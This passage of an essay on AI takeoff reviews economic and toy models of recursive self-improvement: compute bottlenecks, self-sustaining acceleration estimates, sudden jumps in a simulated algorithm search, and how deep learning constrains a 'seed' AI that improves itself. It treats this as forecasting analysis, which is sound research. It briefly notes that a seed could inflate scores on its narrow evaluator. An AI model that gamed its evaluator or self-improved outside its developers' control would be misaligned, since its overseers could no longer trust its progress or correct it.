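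Forethought's March study gives several reasons to think that researchers could work around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Automated researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and work more on prompts and scaffolding, which need few large tests.

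The reply that experiments will need less compute works only if an experiment of a given size stays useful. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve both the leading models and the experiments. If researchers always need to test close to the size of the newest model, they can run no more of those tests than before. Small experiments can also mislead, as they did in AutoML-Zero. The forecasts for GPT-4 are good evidence that developers can predict how a known design will perform as it grows, but weaker evidence that they can spot a new design's advantage early.

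Any such bottleneck would slow an isolated seed more than a company. The published experiments behind Barnett's 27 innovations would take one modern chip about 118 years to run. If a seed needed those experiments, thinking faster would not shorten that time. If careful reasoning could replace most of them, the seed might recover the innovations much sooner, but it would have to reason well from the start.

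### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for a test that works while people still do part of the research. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs such as human researchers or computers stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Their basic model adds up two effects of better algorithms. Past discoveries can make the next one harder or easier to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can do more research. Growth accelerates if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the amount of new improvement per month by more than 1% in total, which is equivalent to r > 1. In the illustration without a penalty for parallel work, this increase is about 1.17% when r is 1.2 and about 0.57% when r is 0.7.

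By this reasoning, progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, so Good was wrong to think that an explosion must follow once a machine can design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a feedback loop may weaken when another input runs short, such as data, computation or the human judgement that researchers call taste.

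They tried to calculate how close AI companies are to the threshold, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to 2.4-fold, compared with fourfold at 15%.

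Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers' reports may be a poor measure of research output, and the effect of each point has grown recently. They conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough, but could be soon. The result concerns companies with thousands of employees and models that already contain a lot of human knowledge, so it doesn't establish a minimum for what a seed would need.

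They add that AI might accelerate only in a narrow sense. A system could become very good at improving scores on AI research tests without getting much better at other work, or at finding one type of algorithmic improvement while slow progress on other types limits it. This is a particular concern for a seed whose evaluator covers only a few tasks. Such a seed could go through many doublings by its own measure and still be far below human researchers in general.

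### A model in which progress jumps

All these models produce smooth curves because they treat research as a steady supply of small improvements. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, instead simulates the search for better algorithms. Each algorithm is a point on a grid with one to eight dimensions and has an intelligence value. The values are generated by a method used to draw mountains in computer graphics, so neighbouring algorithms tend to be about equally intelligent.

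The simulated AI starts at a random point. In each round its resources grow by 0.1%, and it moves to a better neighbour if there is one. It then examines every algorithm in the surrounding region and switches to the best. In the code, the number of algorithms it can examine grows roughly with the square of its intelligence, until the region reaches the edge of the grid.

This can produce sudden jumps. The AI climbs to a local peak and stays there because nothing within reach is better. Its resources keep growing, which slowly widens the region it can search. When a higher peak comes within reach, the AI moves there at once, and its greater intelligence widens the region again. In one run, a single jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent, whereas growth in resources alone would have multiplied its intelligence by less than eight over a full run of 2,048 rounds.

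Niplav ran the model once on each of 14 grids, the largest of which held about 43 million algorithms. Nine runs had at least one jump after the first round. Jumps seemed to be later and larger on bigger grids, but 14 runs are too few to establish a pattern, and one of the runs with the most dimensions had only early, medium-sized jumps.

The result follows almost directly from the design, because a search whose reach grows with success will often produce jumps on a landscape with separate peaks. Niplav points out that the landscape of real algorithms probably looks nothing like mountains, because most algorithms are worthless and only a few are extremely good. A branching tree might represent them better than a grid. Niplav wrote in a later comment that they no longer endorsed the post very much.

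The mechanism may still be real. OOPS made such a jump when it found its general program for the Towers of Hanoi after days of searching. If so, r for a seed would be an average over long stalls and sudden gains. Someone measuring the seed's progress during a stall would conclude that it had stopped for good, when it might only have needed a slightly wider search.

### Whether self-improvement fits deep learning

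In early descriptions, a seed AI reads its own source code, finds a weakness and rewrites the code to fix it. Some critics argue that today's AI is poorly suited to this. Training sets the billions of weights in a neural network, and they don't divide neatly into parts that a system could inspect and redesign one at a time. To get a much more capable model, developers usually train a new one, which may cost tens of millions to billions of dollars.

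The critics accept that AI will help build its successors, but they expect progress to stay gradual because each round will be expensive. They think people who predicted a fast takeoff because they expected programs to rewrite themselves should now be less confident.

One reply is that a system can improve itself without editing its weights. The code that trains a language model is short and readable, and an AI that finds a better version can use it to train a better successor. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already rewrite their own scaffolding without any training, though they still depend on an underlying language model.

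Forethought's answer to the point about retraining is that developers can use part of each improvement to shorten the next training run. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Its August study tested this by assuming that training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. This changed the chances of a rapid burst of progress by at most two percentage points. The test assumes that training can always become shorter, which may be false if some runs depend on slow real-world tests.

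In these models, the cost in dollars is less of an obstacle than time, because a company that already owns its computers can use the same machines for every round. A system that must train for two months before it can use an improvement can't take off in a weekend, but it could still achieve several years' worth of progress in one year. The argument from deep learning is therefore strong against the old picture of a lone program that transforms itself overnight, but much weaker against rapid progress at a company where AI does the research.

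The need for long training runs also affects what counts as a small seed. A bare program that discovered deep learning would face the same long runs, with fewer computers and no existing model to start from. It could avoid them only by finding a learning method that people don't yet know. Forethought mentions such a shift as one way around a shortage of computation, perhaps to systems that AI researchers design directly instead of training. Such a discovery could make both recovery and takeoff much faster, but past rates of improvement are little help in estimating how likely it is.
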